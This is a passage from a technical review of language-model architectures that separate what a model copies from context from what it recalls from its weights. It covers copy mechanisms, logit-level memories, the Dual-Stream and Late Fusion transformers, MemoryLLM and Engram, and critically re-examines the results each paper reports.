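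Here $P_{\text{vocab}}$ is the generator's prediction, and $P_{\text{copy}}(w)$ is the total attention on every occurrence of $w$ in the article. In this design attention weights directly become probability, although they are usually a poor measure of contribution. The formula is most informative for words outside the vocabulary. The generator can't produce "Muhammadu Buhari", so when that name appears in a summary, the copying term supplies all of its probability.

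For other words, the generator reads the article too, so a low copying share doesn't mean that the word came from the weights alone. See and colleagues give the example of a summary that says Germany "beat" Argentina where the article uses only "victorious" and "win". The generator can produce the new word by attending to those two words.

The average value of $p_{\text{gen}}$ is also hard to interpret. It was about 0.53 at the end of training but 0.17 in use. *To Point or Not to Point* (Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021), a later study of the same model, reports an average of 0.204 over all tokens and 0.915 at the ends of sentences. Sentence-final punctuation made up 5% of the tokens but 22% of the total $p_{\text{gen}}$. A summary with more full stops would therefore look more "generated", even if the model had copied every fact in it. When Wilber and colleagues forced the network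 to generate more often, it produced simple paraphrases along with factual errors.

### Adding logits instead of probabilities

A memory can also add its scores to the model's logits before the softmax. The combined logit of each token is then $z_{\text{model}} + z_{\text{memory}}$, and for two candidate tokens $a$ and $b$

$$\ln\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = \bigl[z_{\text{model}}(a)-z_{\text{model}}(b)\bigr] + \bigl[z_{\text{memory}}(a)-z_{\text{memory}}(b)\bigr]$$

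Each source makes an exact contribution to the balance between the tokens. Steerling-8B, a model whose output layer adds up contributions from labelled concepts, relies on the same property. But the effect on probability depends on the other source. Suppose "Berlin" and "Bonn" are the only candidates and the memory favours "Berlin" by 2:

| Model's own preference for "Berlin" (difference in logits) | Probability of "Berlin" without memory | With memory | Change in percentage points |
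|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | +10.1 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% | +38.1 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.8% | +1.6 |

The memory contributes the same amount each time, so no single percentage describes its effect. The two methods also limit the memory differently. With probability mixing and $\lambda = 0.25$, a token always keeps at least three-quarters of the probability the model gave it, even if the memory gives it zero. Adding logits guarantees no such minimum, so a large enough negative score from the memory can practically rule a token out.

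Grave and colleagues tried an intermediate version that put the model's scores and the cache's scores into a single softmax. The probability still splits exactly into a model part and a cache part, because the softmax adds the exponentials of the scores, but the cache's weight now increases with the strength of its matches. This version did slightly worse than ordinary mixing, with perplexities of 74.9 against 74.6 on newspaper text and 73.5 against 72.1 on Wikipedia text.

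### A notebook that can erase a fact

Fountzoulas (2026), in *Kathleen Remembers*, tested logit addition on a small recurrent model without attention. It predicts text one byte at a time, which for plain English means one character. Its memory, the notebook, is a single vector of 2,048 numbers. At each byte, the model forms a key from the preceding seven bytes, binds it mathematically to a vector for the new byte, and adds the result to the notebook. A learned gate controls how strongly it writes. To predict the next byte, the model forms a key from the latest seven bytes, retrieves the vector $r$ stored under that key, and adds the notebook's scores to its own:

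$$z = z_{\text{model}} + s\,rC^{\top}$$

where $C$ holds a fixed vector for each of the 256 possible bytes and $s$ is a learned scale.

The notebook is the sum of everything written to it, so subtracting what the model wrote for one fact should remove that fact. Fountzoulas planted five random key-value pairs in filler text and erased one of them. Accuracy on the erased pair fell from 82.5% to 4.3%, where chance is 3.8%, while accuracy on the other four was 84.1%. Reading from the notebook alone gave 3.5% on the erased pair, so the fact was no longer in the notebook, rather than still there but masked by the rest of the model.

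Fountzoulas used the same subtraction to trace sources, by erasing each pair in turn and recording which erasure lowered the chosen byte's logit most. This identified the correct pair for 100% of the bytes the model got right. The test had only five candidates and left out wrong answers, which are often what an auditor most wants to trace. Erasure also requires the original text of the fact, to recompute what the model wrote to the notebook. In a later version, each write slightly shrinks what the notebook already holds, so an exact subtraction would also have to account for that.

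The planted pairs were random strings, which the weights could not have learned, so the test does not cover facts that the weights also hold. The single-author study used models with 0.2 to 3.4 million parameters and tested erasure and source tracing only on synthetic text. Fountzoulas has filed a provisional patent application for the method.

One set of logits can overwhelm another, as happened in an earlier version of the model. On texts four times as long as those in training, the notebook alone recalled the planted value with 90% accuracy, but the full model scored 0.5%. The recurrent part's logits had drifted at the unfamiliar length and outweighed the notebook's correct ones. Training on texts of varying lengths fixed the problem.

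In the final version, the notebook recalled about 81% of values both at the training length of 512 bytes and at 2,048 bytes. An attention head added to the same recurrent model scored 100% at 512 bytes and 0% at 2,048, but it was a single head without the techniques that modern transformers use to handle longer texts. On repeated words in Wikipedia text, attention gave gains of 0.83 to 1.04 bits per byte, compared with 0.15 to 0.27 for the notebook, and its advantage persisted at 2,048 bytes.

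The notebook also added little to a version of the model that predicts whole words. At the training length, its gain on repeated words was 0.07 in one run and −0.06 in another. Fountzoulas suggests that if "wonderful" has appeared earlier, the model can recall the remaining letters exactly after "wond". On this account, the key fails to match when the model predicts whole words because the words around a repeated word usually differ from those around its first appearance. Most language models use tokens much closer to words than to bytes, so this result is a serious obstacle to using the notebook in them.

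### Reading an item without passing it on

In kNN-LM, similarity to the query determines how strongly an entry votes, but a similar passage may still be misleading. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, tested whether a model can read an item and separately control how much that item affects the prediction. Their method, Warrant, computes a gate $g_j$ from the query and each item, and applies it after the attention weights $\alpha_j$:

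$$h = \sum_j g_j\,\alpha_j\,v_j, \qquad \lambda_{\min} \le g_j \le 1$$

Because the system does not rescale the weights to sum to one afterwards, lowering one item's gate weakens that item without strengthening the others. The result $h$ feeds into the scores the model uses to make its prediction.

Adding a gate usually requires adding a route from the items to the prediction, and the route alone could change performance. Yu and Ha therefore trained three versions of each model: the original, one with the route fully open, and one with the route and a learned gate. CyGNet, which predicts events from a history of past ones, illustrates why the middle version matters. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, where 1 means that the model always ranks the correct answer first:

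| CyGNet dataset | Original | Open route | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT | 0.1478 | 0.1453 | 0.1478 |
| ICEWS14 | 0.2195 | 0.2102 | 0.2196 |
| ICEWS18 | 0.1536 | 0.1438 | 0.1501 |

The open route did harm, and the gate undid all or part of that harm without clearly improving on the original model. Across 32 combinations of model and dataset, the gated version beat the original in 27. But compared with the open route, the gate raised the average score in only 18 combinations and lowered it in 12, so much of the overall gain came from the route.

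The evidence that the gate separates reading from influence comes mainly from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset with labelled supporting sentences. A language model had to pick these out from distractors. With the route open, the model gave distractors slightly more attention than supporting sentences. The learned gates averaged 0.888 for supporting sentences, 0.505 for distractors chosen to be difficult and 0.467 for random ones. Performance barely changed. The mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.9111 to 0.9141 over five training runs, which is less than the typical variation between runs. Yu and Ha tested only how the model selects evidence, so the effect on generated answers is unknown.

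There seems to be room for better control. In another HotpotQA model, Shapley values measured how much each of the five passages with the most attention contributed to predicting the correct evidence. In 54% of examples, the passage with the most attention had a negative value. Choosing the best subset with knowledge of the correct answer raised the mean reciprocal rank by 0.0425. The learned gate raised it by only 0.0009 in the main experiment with the same kind of model, although the two experiments used different training budgets.

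An item with a low gate value can still influence the output. In two of the HotpotQA models, the gate's minimum, $\lambda_{\min}$, was 0.7, so every passage kept at least 70% of its weight on the gated route. In the experiment with labelled distractors, the language model read the question and all the candidate sentences as one input. One sentence's vector can therefore contain information from another before the gate acts, so even a gate of zero on a distractor would not remove its influence.

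## The Dual-Stream Transformer and the Late Fusion Architecture

Combining a memory's prediction with the transformer's only at the output doesn't separate the contributions to the transformer's own prediction. Kerce and Fox try to separate them within the transformer in their Dual-Stream Transformer (March 2026), where the running vector is the sum of two streams. Attention writes to the token stream, $x_t$, which starts as the token embedding. FFNs write to $x_e$, which starts at zero. Kerce and Fox call $x_e$ the context stream, but "FFN stream" is clearer because "context" normally means the text in the input window.

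The design also has a frozen mode, in which the token stream never changes. In *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, Kerce and Fox (2026) build a second design, the Late Fusion Architecture, on this mode and test whether its attention heads have clearer roles than those of a standard transformer.

### What attention can carry

In the default mode, each layer makes two updates:

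$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \mathrm{Attn}\bigl(Q, K \text{ from } x_t + x_e;\;\; V \text{ from } x_t\bigr)$$

$$x_e \leftarrow x_e + \mathrm{FFN}(x_t + x_e)$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values. After the last layer, the model adds the two streams, normalizes the sum and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, so the logits split into a token-stream part and an FFN-stream part. An analyst could make the same split in an ordinary transformer by adding up the attention terms and the FFN terms separately. The main difference is that a Dual-Stream head computes its values from the token stream alone, while an ordinary head computes them from the whole running vector, including whatever earlier FFNs have added.

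To see what this rules out, take a model with two layers and one head in each, and leave out normalization. Let $e_j$ be the embedding at position $j$, let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the attention weights in the two layers, and let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the fixed matrices that each head applies to what it carries. The token stream at position $i$ ends up as

$$x_{t,i} = e_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,e_j M_1 + \sum_j \beta_{ij}\,e_j M_2 + \sum_{j,k} \beta_{ij}\,\alpha_{jk}\,e_k M_1 M_2$$

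Every term is the embedding of some input token, multiplied by attention weights and fixed matrices. The first layer's FFN affects only $\beta$, the second head's attention weights. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes the same linear structure in models without FFNs. The token stream works like one of those models, except that FFNs influence its attention weights. Normalization doesn't let the FFNs directly affect the values, because the model normalizes the input to the values using the token stream's own statistics.

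In an ordinary transformer, an early FFN can add a fact about Berlin at the word "Germany", and a later head can carry that fact to the last position. The Dual-Stream default mode prevents this because its heads can carry over only what the token stream holds, such as the word "Germany" itself. An FFN at the last position then has to supply "Berlin", and its contribution appears in the FFN stream.

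### Why the streams are not context and memory

The FFN stream still depends on the context, because the FFNs read both streams. As in the one-layer example of leakage, an auditor who counted the whole FFN stream as parametric memory would wrongly attribute part of a document's influence to memory. To make the stream reflect only parametric memory, a designer would have to cut the FFNs off from the context, as *MemoryLLM* does.

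The FFNs can in turn influence the token stream through the queries and keys. In the multiple-choice question about World War II, a Dual-Stream FFN could identify 1945 as the right year and so change where later heads attend. A head would then copy the letter B from the prompt, and the answer would be attributed to the token stream even though knowledge stored in the FFN had determined it. Computing queries and keys from the token stream alone would prevent this, but FFN outputs could then no longer help determine where the heads attend.

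The token stream also contains some parametric memory, because associations held in the embedding and unembedding matrices contribute to its part of the logits even when the model has no document. So the default mode guarantees that no FFN output travels between positions as content, but it doesn't supply the missing context-alone run.

### Freezing the token stream

In the frozen mode, the token stream remains equal to the token embedding in every layer, and attention and FFNs both write to $x_e$:

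$$x_t = e, \qquad x_e \leftarrow x_e + \mathrm{Attn}\bigl(Q, K \text{ from } e + x_e;\;\; V \text{ from } e\bigr) + \mathrm{FFN}(e + x_e)$$

"Frozen" refers to the vector at each position. Training still adjusts the embeddings along with all the other weights.

The two streams now help very little in tracing the output to its sources, because the token stream contributes only the embedding of the last token and $x_e$ contains everything else, including words that attention copied from a document. Kerce and Fox nevertheless call this frozen mode the one with maximum interpretability, because a head that reads from "Germany" always gets only the embedding of "Germany". In the default mode, the token stream at "Germany" may also hold information that earlier heads moved there from other words.

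Freezing the values greatly reduces the number of paths by which attention can move content. Every head then takes its values from the original embeddings, so in an attention-only model with one head per layer, each layer adds one path instead of doubling the number. A 96-layer model of this kind has 97 paths instead of a 29-digit number of them. This count excludes the influence of queries and keys on where heads attend, and an FFN can still process whatever arrives at its own position.

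The restriction also prevents heads from carrying a representation that combines several words. At the word "York" in "New York", an ordinary model can build up a representation of the city, which later heads carry wherever it is needed. With frozen values, the heads have to carry "New" and "York" separately, and an FFN at the destination has to combine them again.

In the version used for the Late Fusion Architecture, the heads don't transform the embeddings at all. Each head works on its own slice of the vector, so with six heads, each moves one-sixth of a word's embedding:

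$$\text{output of head } h \text{ at position } i = \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, e^{(h)}_j$$

where $e^{(h)}_j$ is the slice of the embedding at $j$ that belongs to head $h$. The attention weights therefore describe this output more completely than they describe the output of an ordinary head, since the content at each position is known. A large weight on "Berlin" still shows only that one-sixth of the word's embedding was copied, and the effect on the logit depends on what that slice contains.

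*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) reports a failed attempt at something similar. The design tied each head's output to the vocabulary so that it would decode into tokens. The heads learned to reproduce the general frequency of words regardless of the input, because this was the easiest way to lower the loss. A frozen-stream head without value weights can't do this in the same way, because it learns only which positions to attend to and has no trained values that could converge to a constant.

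### How much the heads may mix

Besides separating the streams, Kerce and Fox limit how content passes between heads. They offer four kinds of matrix for the value and output steps of attention and for the two steps of an FFN. Queries and keys always use an ordinary dense matrix.

| Option | What it can do with the heads' slices | Weights per matrix (512 numbers, 8 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Pass each slice on unchanged | 0 |
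| Independent | Transform each slice freely, with no exchange between slices | 32,768 |
| Kronecker | Add up whole slices, each multiplied by a single number | 64 |
| Dense | Combine all the numbers freely | 262,144 |

If $x_h$ is the slice of head $h$, the Kronecker option computes

$$y_k = \sum_h W_{kh}\,x_h$$

where each $W_{kh}$ is one number. A person can read the whole matrix as a table of how much each head receives from every other head. In the trained models with six heads, one head exchanged content with many of the others, and the weights grew from about 1 in the first layer to as much as 3.5 in the last. The option also leaves very little room for storing facts in the matrices that act on what attention carries, because 64 numbers can rescale and combine slices but can't turn the embedding of "Germany" into that of "Berlin". Any associations that attention uses have to be in the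 embeddings or in the weights for queries and keys.

Neither of the two middle options, Kronecker and independent, can do everything the other can. The Kronecker option can't change the numbers within a slice relative to one another, and the independent option can't move anything from one slice to another. Kerce and Fox are therefore wrong to include these two in a hierarchy where each option can approximate everything the previous ones can do.

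To measure the cost, they trained small models on grade-school teaching material and compared the loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token on text held out from training:

| Attention | FFNs | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

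Making the FFNs independent accounts for more than half of the performance lost under full independence, which suggests that FFNs benefit more than attention does from combining information across heads. Kerce and Fox recommend Kronecker attention with dense FFNs.

The 2.5% understates how much that recommendation raises the loss, because the dense model in the first row already has separate streams. In another comparison, all the models used Kronecker attention and only the streams differed. The loss was 2.58 with a single stream, 2.67 in the default mode and 2.66 in the frozen mode. Separating the streams therefore adds about 3%, and the total increase over a standard transformer is probably closer to 6%. The two comparisons used different vocabularies and amounts of training, so that total is only an estimate.

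The losses also vary between experiments by much more than these differences. A model with six heads, Kronecker attention, a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens and three rounds of training has a loss of 2.48 in the table above, but 2.84 in an experiment on the number of heads. A frozen model with Kronecker attention has a loss of 2.66 in one place and 1.84 in another. Differences in data or training time could explain this, and comparisons within one experiment may still be sound. But each configuration has only one reported loss in each experiment, with no measure of variation between runs, so it is unclear whether the gap of 0.01 between the default and frozen modes reflects a real difference.

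Kerce and Fox also multiplied the attention scores of trained models by 16 before the softmax, which makes each head attend almost entirely to one token. The loss rose by 16% with Kronecker attention, 20% with dense attention and 27% with independent attention. They interpret this as a sign that the models learned procedures based on selecting individual tokens. If so, the restrictions on mixing don't explain it, since the dense model also kept working, with its loss rising to 2.16, nearly the same as the Kronecker model's 2.14. In the frozen mode, this sharpening makes a head easier to read, because its output is then close to a copy from a single token, but it also raises the loss.

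### What freezing may cost when a model has to read

A small rise in average loss can hide a large decline in one ability. The closest independent evidence comes from *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026). He, Liu and colleagues trained models with 780 million parameters, including one in which every layer reused the first layer's value vectors. *Value Residual Learning* (2024) introduced this design, called SVFormer, to save memory. The first layer's values depend only on the token embeddings, so no head in SVFormer can carry anything that an FFN has computed. The same is true in the frozen mode.

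| 780-million-parameter model | Loss (bits per byte) | SQuAD | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard values | 0.722 | 0.396 | 0.291 |
| First-layer values in every layer | 0.741 | 0.230 | 0.229 |
| Values from token embeddings in the last third of layers | 0.719 | 0.396 | 0.297 |

SVFormer, in which every layer uses the first layer's values, had a 2.6% higher loss, about the same increase as in the comparison by Kerce and Fox. But its score on SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage, fell by 42%. Answering from a supplied passage is the ability that an auditor of a RAG system would most want to preserve. SVFormer is less restricted than the frozen designs in that it keeps a dense output matrix in every layer. However, it shares one set of values across all layers and has a single stream, so its results don't directly measure how much performance the Dual-Stream model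 loses in frozen mode.

He et al. found no such penalty when they restricted the change to the last third of the layers (bottom row). Freezing the values only in those layers would probably preserve the model's reading ability. But heads in the earlier layers could then carry FFN output between positions again, so the guarantee would hold only for the late layers.

### Removing one stream

Kerce and Fox removed or replaced each stream in a trained model, using the default mode and Kronecker attention:

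| Change | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | |
| Set the token stream to zero | 3.89 | 36% |
| Replace the token stream with random token embeddings | 3.65 | 28% |
| Set the FFN stream to zero | 3.12 | 9.5% |

They conclude that the token stream carries essential information and that the FFN stream refines it. The results support a narrower claim, partly because it is unclear where in the network they removed the token stream. If the stream were zero from the first layer on, the FFNs would receive the same input at every position, and the model would make the same prediction everywhere. A loss of 3.89 is equivalent to choosing among about 49 equally likely tokens, which seems far too good for such a model. They therefore probably removed the stream at or near the output, after the FFNs had used it.

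In that case, the 36% and 9.5% measure how much the prediction depends on each stream's direct contribution, not how much each stream matters to the computation as a whole. The FFN stream on its own still includes what the FFNs took from the copied text. Removing both streams would leave one fixed prediction for every position, which would be much worse than either 3.12 or 3.89. Adding one stream to an empty model would therefore help far more than removing it from the full model hurts, because the streams overlap heavily, as the two sources do in the Berlin case.

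The text also reverses one of the results. Random embeddings did less damage than zeros ("28% versus 36%"), but the text describes them as more damaging and infers that the model needs the specific content of the token stream, not merely some non-zero input. Because random embeddings did less damage even though they supply wrong words, part of the 36% may come from the unusual scale of a stream set to zero, the same problem that led Rushing and Nanda to advise against zero ablation.

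### Position and meaning in the Late Fusion Architecture

The Late Fusion Architecture combines a frozen token stream with independent attention heads and dense FFNs. It is called "late fusion" because the model adds the two streams together for its prediction only at the output. However, queries, keys and FFNs read the sum of the streams at every layer, so the streams' information combines long before the output.

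Kerce and Fox test whether some heads follow word order while others follow word meaning, and whether an analyst can disable one kind without harming the other. This separation is different from the one between context and memory. They trained models of 13 to 22 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then gave the models pairs of prompts, such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it." and the same sentences with the two nouns swapped. The word "it" should refer to the key in both.

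The position-dependence score measures how much a head's attention changes with the target word's position. A head that attends to "key" equally in both orders scores zero, and one that favours whichever noun came last scores higher. Kerce and Fox call any head above 0.075 a recency head. In the last of the six layers, the highest score was 0.276 in the Late Fusion model and 0.058 in a standard transformer. They take this as evidence that the separate streams keep information about position distinct from meaning until the end, while the standard model blends the two in the early layers.

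That comparison covers only the last layer. The standard model has a head that scores 0.19 in its second layer, so the comparison across the whole network is 0.276 against 0.19. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the equations. Kerce and Fox say the token stream carries position, but that stream is frozen and holds each word's embedding, which is the same wherever the word appears. Under these equations, any sensitivity to position must come from the queries and keys, which are computed from both streams.

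### Disabling the recency heads

If position and meaning are separate, disabling the recency heads should not change the model's preference for the appropriate noun over the distractor. Kerce and Fox measured this with a semantic preference score, which is higher when the preference is stronger, and reported the change as Cohen's $d$, the average change divided by the spread of the scores. It was −0.158 for the Late Fusion model, which the paper's abstract contrasts with −0.672 for "baselines".

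The −0.672 belongs to CFM, a more restricted variant with independent FFNs as well as independent attention heads. The standard transformer scored −0.298. The Late Fusion model still did better, even with seven heads disabled, compared with three in the standard model. But the Late Fusion model's preference for the right noun was very weak to begin with. It fell from 0.0058 to 0.0008, a loss of 86%, while CFM's fell from 0.0201 to 0.0068, a loss of 66%. The Late Fusion model's $d$ is small because the change was small compared with the variation between prompts, even though the model lost most of its preference.

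The result for a single head is better evidence. Disabling only the top recency head in the Late Fusion model raised the preference score by about 0.002, while disabling the standard model's top recency head lowered it by about 0.008. That head in the Late Fusion model seems to track position without helping the model choose the right noun.

The division is less clear for the head that Kerce and Fox present as the leading example of semantic processing. It attends most strongly to the correct word in 14 of their 29 test cases (48.3%), but its position-dependence score is 0.23, the second highest in the model and well above the threshold for a recency head. It is therefore one of the seven disabled heads.

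### Stable heads and strong heads

Another test measured how often a head preferred the same noun in both orders. Averaged over three pairs of nouns, 42% of the tested heads in the Late Fusion model were stable in this way, compared with 19% in the standard transformer and 11% in CFM. The results for the individual pairs were 50%, 27% and 50% for the Late Fusion model and 25%, 20% and 12.5% for the standard model. Each of the standard model's percentages represents a single stable head, out of what must have been four, five and eight tested heads. One more stable head per pair would have raised the standard model's average to 38%. With so few pairs and heads, the difference is suggestive at most.

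The strongest heads in the two models were also similar. The best head in the Late Fusion model gave the correct word 32.3% of its attention on average, compared with 31.5% for the best head in the standard model. Twelve heads in the Late Fusion model picked the correct word in over 30% of cases, compared with seven in the standard model. The architecture may therefore increase the number of heads that track references without improving the best one.

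All of these tests except the interventions measure attention weights, which are a poor measure of what a head contributes. This is less of a problem for a head that copies fixed embeddings than for one in the standard model, where the vector at "key" may contain information from other words. The same attention score can therefore mean different things in the two models.

### Which change produced the benefit?

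The Late Fusion model differs from the standard transformer in two ways, because it has a frozen stream and independent attention heads. Kerce and Fox trained a control, D-Cas, that has the frozen stream but dense attention:

| Model | Token stream | Attention heads | FFNs | Loss | Highest score in last layer | Cohen's $d$ | Stable heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not separate | Dense | Dense | 1.811 | 0.058 | −0.298 | 19% |
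| D-Cas | Frozen | Dense | Dense | 1.840 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Late Fusion | Frozen | Independent | Dense | 1.906 | 0.276 | −0.158 | 42% |
| CFM | Frozen | Independent | Independent | 2.102 | 0.032 | −0.672 | 11% |

Freezing the stream raises loss by 1.6%, and making the heads independent raises it by another 3.6%, for a total of 5.2%. Some of the second increase may come from having fewer weights, since independent matrices are much smaller than dense ones.

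Kerce and Fox report no scores for the control on the claimed benefits. They say only that it showed no specialization and that frozen streams alone are not enough. By their own account, then, separating the streams did not produce the clearer heads by itself, although their paper presents stream independence as the cause. The Dual-Stream paper also suggests this, since it reports the same 48.3% for the same head in a model with independent attention and compares it with a model that has dense attention. Independent heads are not sufficient either, because CFM has both a frozen stream and independent attention but performs worst on every measure. The benefit appears only when the attention heads are independent and the FFNs can still combine information across them.

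The appendix gives D-Cas, the Late Fusion model and CFM the same frozen-stream update, in which values and attention outputs pass through unchanged. If that holds for all three, it is unclear which attention matrices are dense in one model and independent in the others, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Testing a model with independent attention heads, dense FFNs and an ordinary single stream would show whether the frozen stream helps make heads distinct. If its heads were as distinct as those of the Late Fusion model, a designer could get the same benefit without separating the streams and avoid SVFormer's loss of reading ability. The only reason left for freezing the token stream would then be the guarantee about what attention can carry. That guarantee follows from the equations and holds at any model size, whereas the results on specialized heads come from models thousands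 of times smaller than those companies deploy.

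## Stored memory looked up by token

The Dual-Stream Transformer restricts what attention can carry but still gives its FFNs access to the context. *MemoryLLM*, a February 2026 paper from researchers at Apple, instead leaves attention unchanged and gives each FFN only the token at its own position. Because the model's vocabulary is finite, an analyst can compute every possible output of these FFNs and list them in a table.

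### The FFN as a key-value memory

The design builds on Geva and colleagues' 2021 account of FFNs as key-value memories. They looked for the training text that activated each key in a small model, and people then labelled what those passages had in common, such as a phrase or a topic.

Guo and Chen (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in Transformers*, show that an FFN has exactly the form of a lookup. They start with a knowledge base $E$, a matrix with one row per entry, which the running vector $x$ searches by a kind of attention. The search uses ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, so entries that match poorly drop out completely:

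$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{xW_Q\,(EW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + b_1\right) EW_V + b_2$$

Here $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, $b_1$ sets a threshold for each entry, and $b_2$ is a constant. If $E$ never changes, the matrices can be multiplied together in advance:

$$W_1 = \frac{W_Q\,(EW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad W_2 = EW_V$$

This leaves $\mathrm{ReLU}(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$, the standard formula for an FFN. Guo and Chen ran no experiments, and the same algebra applies to an FFN with random weights, so it doesn't show that the entries hold facts a person would recognize.

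Even with clear entries, an analyst would still have to account for the query. In an ordinary transformer, the query $x$ changes with the context, so there is no list of possible queries to check.

### One entry per token

MemoryLLM makes that list finite. If $t$ is the token at a position and $e_t$ is its embedding, each layer computes

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(x_\ell) + m_\ell(t), \qquad m_\ell(t) = \mathrm{FFN}_\ell\bigl(\mathrm{LN}_\ell(e_t)\bigr)$$

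The memory output $m_\ell(t)$ depends on nothing except the token and the weights. Writing $\hat e_t$ for the normalized embedding, it is a weighted sum of stored values $v_u$:

$$m_\ell(t) = \sum_u c_u(t)\,v_u, \qquad c_u(t) = (\hat e_t \cdot k_u)\; s(\hat e_t \cdot g_u)$$

where $k_u$ is a key, $g_u$ is a second set of weights that strengthens or suppresses that key, and $s$ is a nonlinear function.

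The largest model has 24 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its table holds about 3 million vectors and takes up 12.6 GB. An operator can keep the table on disk and load only the entries for the tokens in a given text. In the paper's test, this setup took 14.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 21.5 for a standard model of the same total size.

The table also limits where a fact can enter the computation. Suppose a prompt ends with "The capital of Germany is". At the last position, every FFN adds its stored vector for "is", as it would if the prompt were about France. If the FFNs hold the fact about Berlin, they have to add it earlier, at the word "Germany", and a head has to carry it to the end. The Dual-Stream default mode blocks this route, but it is the only one available when FFNs look up vectors by token, so such a fact always appears under attention in the final sum.

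The entry for "Germany" is the same in every sentence, so it combines whatever the FFNs associate with the country, and attention has to select the capital from it. "York" also has the same entry in "New York" and "Duke of York", so that entry alone can't hold the knowledge specific to the city. Some of that knowledge must be in the attention weights or depend on how attention combines the entries.

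### What the entries reveal

To see how the memory is organized, the researchers grouped all the tokens by the keys they activated in the first layer. The groups made sense to people, with punctuation marks in one, personal names in another and places in a third. Tokens still grouped strongly in later layers. Some of this is expected, because similar words already have similar embeddings and the keys act directly on them. The clusters help a researcher find related entries but don't identify which fact an entry contributes.

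The researchers also scaled down every FFN's output in a trained model and concluded that this hurt recall more than reasoning. The table below shows accuracy with the memory at full and half strength, and the last column gives the score from random guessing.

| Test | Category in the paper | Full strength | Half strength | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Recall | 36.1% | 10.9% | Near 0% |
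| ARC-Easy | Recall | 51.6% | 31.7% | 25% |
| HellaSwag | Reasoning | 37.2% | 33.0% | 25% |
| WinoGrande | Reasoning | 52.3% | 50.1% | 50% |
| BoolQ | Reasoning | 62.1% | 61.3% | 50% |
| PIQA | Reasoning | 70.2% | 68.0% | 50% |

The WinoGrande and BoolQ results here are weak evidence about reasoning, because the full model barely beats chance on WinoGrande and answering "yes" to every BoolQ question would score about 62%. LAMBADA is also an odd test of recall, since the answer is often in the passage. Halving the memory seems to damage prediction in general, since the LAMBADA score collapses and perplexity on Wikipedia text doubles.

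The remaining tests give the conclusion some support. The model's margin above random guessing fell by three-quarters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by about a third on HellaSwag, and by about a tenth on PIQA.

### The price of cutting off the context

FFNs hold about two-thirds of a typical model's parameters, and in MemoryLLM none of these can process context. When both models had 737 million parameters, MemoryLLM's perplexity on web text was 22.1, 12% higher than the standard transformer's 19.7. A MemoryLLM with 1.2 billion parameters scored 20.9, still worse than the smaller standard model. MemoryLLM compares favourably only if the table on disk doesn't count towards its size. The 737-million version then has 245 million parameters, and its 22.1 beats the 23.2 of a standard model with 265 million.

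Flex-MemoryLLM, an intermediate variant, recovers most of the loss by moving some FFN parameters into a module that takes the running vector as input. A model of about 1.2 billion parameters, with 37.5% of its FFN parameters moved, came close to the performance of its standard counterpart after training on 150 billion tokens. The remaining FFN parameters still form a context-free table.

The new module lets context affect the computation again, but the paper describes the module as linear. If it is, an analyst could divide its output into contributions from each of its input terms, apart from the effects of normalization. This isn't possible for an ordinary FFN.

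### Engram's lookup by short phrases

Engram also looks up stored vectors by token, but its purpose is efficiency. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, observe that ordinary models spend several layers recognizing familiar names. In an example they reproduce from earlier work, a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". At "Wales", the running vector represents a country in the first three layers, then a royal title, and Diana herself only in layer 6. A lookup could supply this information in one step.

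Engram uses the last two tokens and the last three tokens as its keys. It first merges variants such as "Apple" and "apple", which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%. That still leaves about 10 billion possible pairs and nearly a quadrillion triples, far too many for each to have its own row. Engram therefore uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any sequence into one of a limited number of row numbers, so unrelated sequences can share a row. To make this sharing less harmful, it uses eight hash functions with separate tables for each sequence length. Two phrases that share a row in one table will usually have different rows in the others.

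The 16 rows together form a vector $e$. A gate compares it with the running vector $h$ and determines how much of it to admit:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \tilde v = \alpha\,W_V e$$

If the stored vector doesn't fit the context, because of a collision or a word with two meanings, the gate can close. A short convolution then mixes in the gated vectors from three, six and nine tokens earlier, and the module adds the result to the residual stream. The main model uses this module in layers 2 and 15 of its 30 layers.

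Cheng and colleagues show examples in which a gate opens at the end of "Alexander the Great" and "Princess of Wales". But the model has eight gates per token, and they chose to display the ones that best matched such phrases. They report that some of the others show no interpretable pattern.

### Memory in place of experts

The main comparison is with mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which replace the FFN in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, so most parameters are idle for any given token. Cheng and colleagues kept a model's total size and computation per token fixed and moved some of the idle parameters from experts to the lookup table. In a model of about 10 billion parameters, the loss fell from 1.725 with experts alone to 1.711 when experts had around 80% of the idle parameters. Reducing the experts' share further raised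 the loss again, and at about 40% it was roughly the same as with experts alone.

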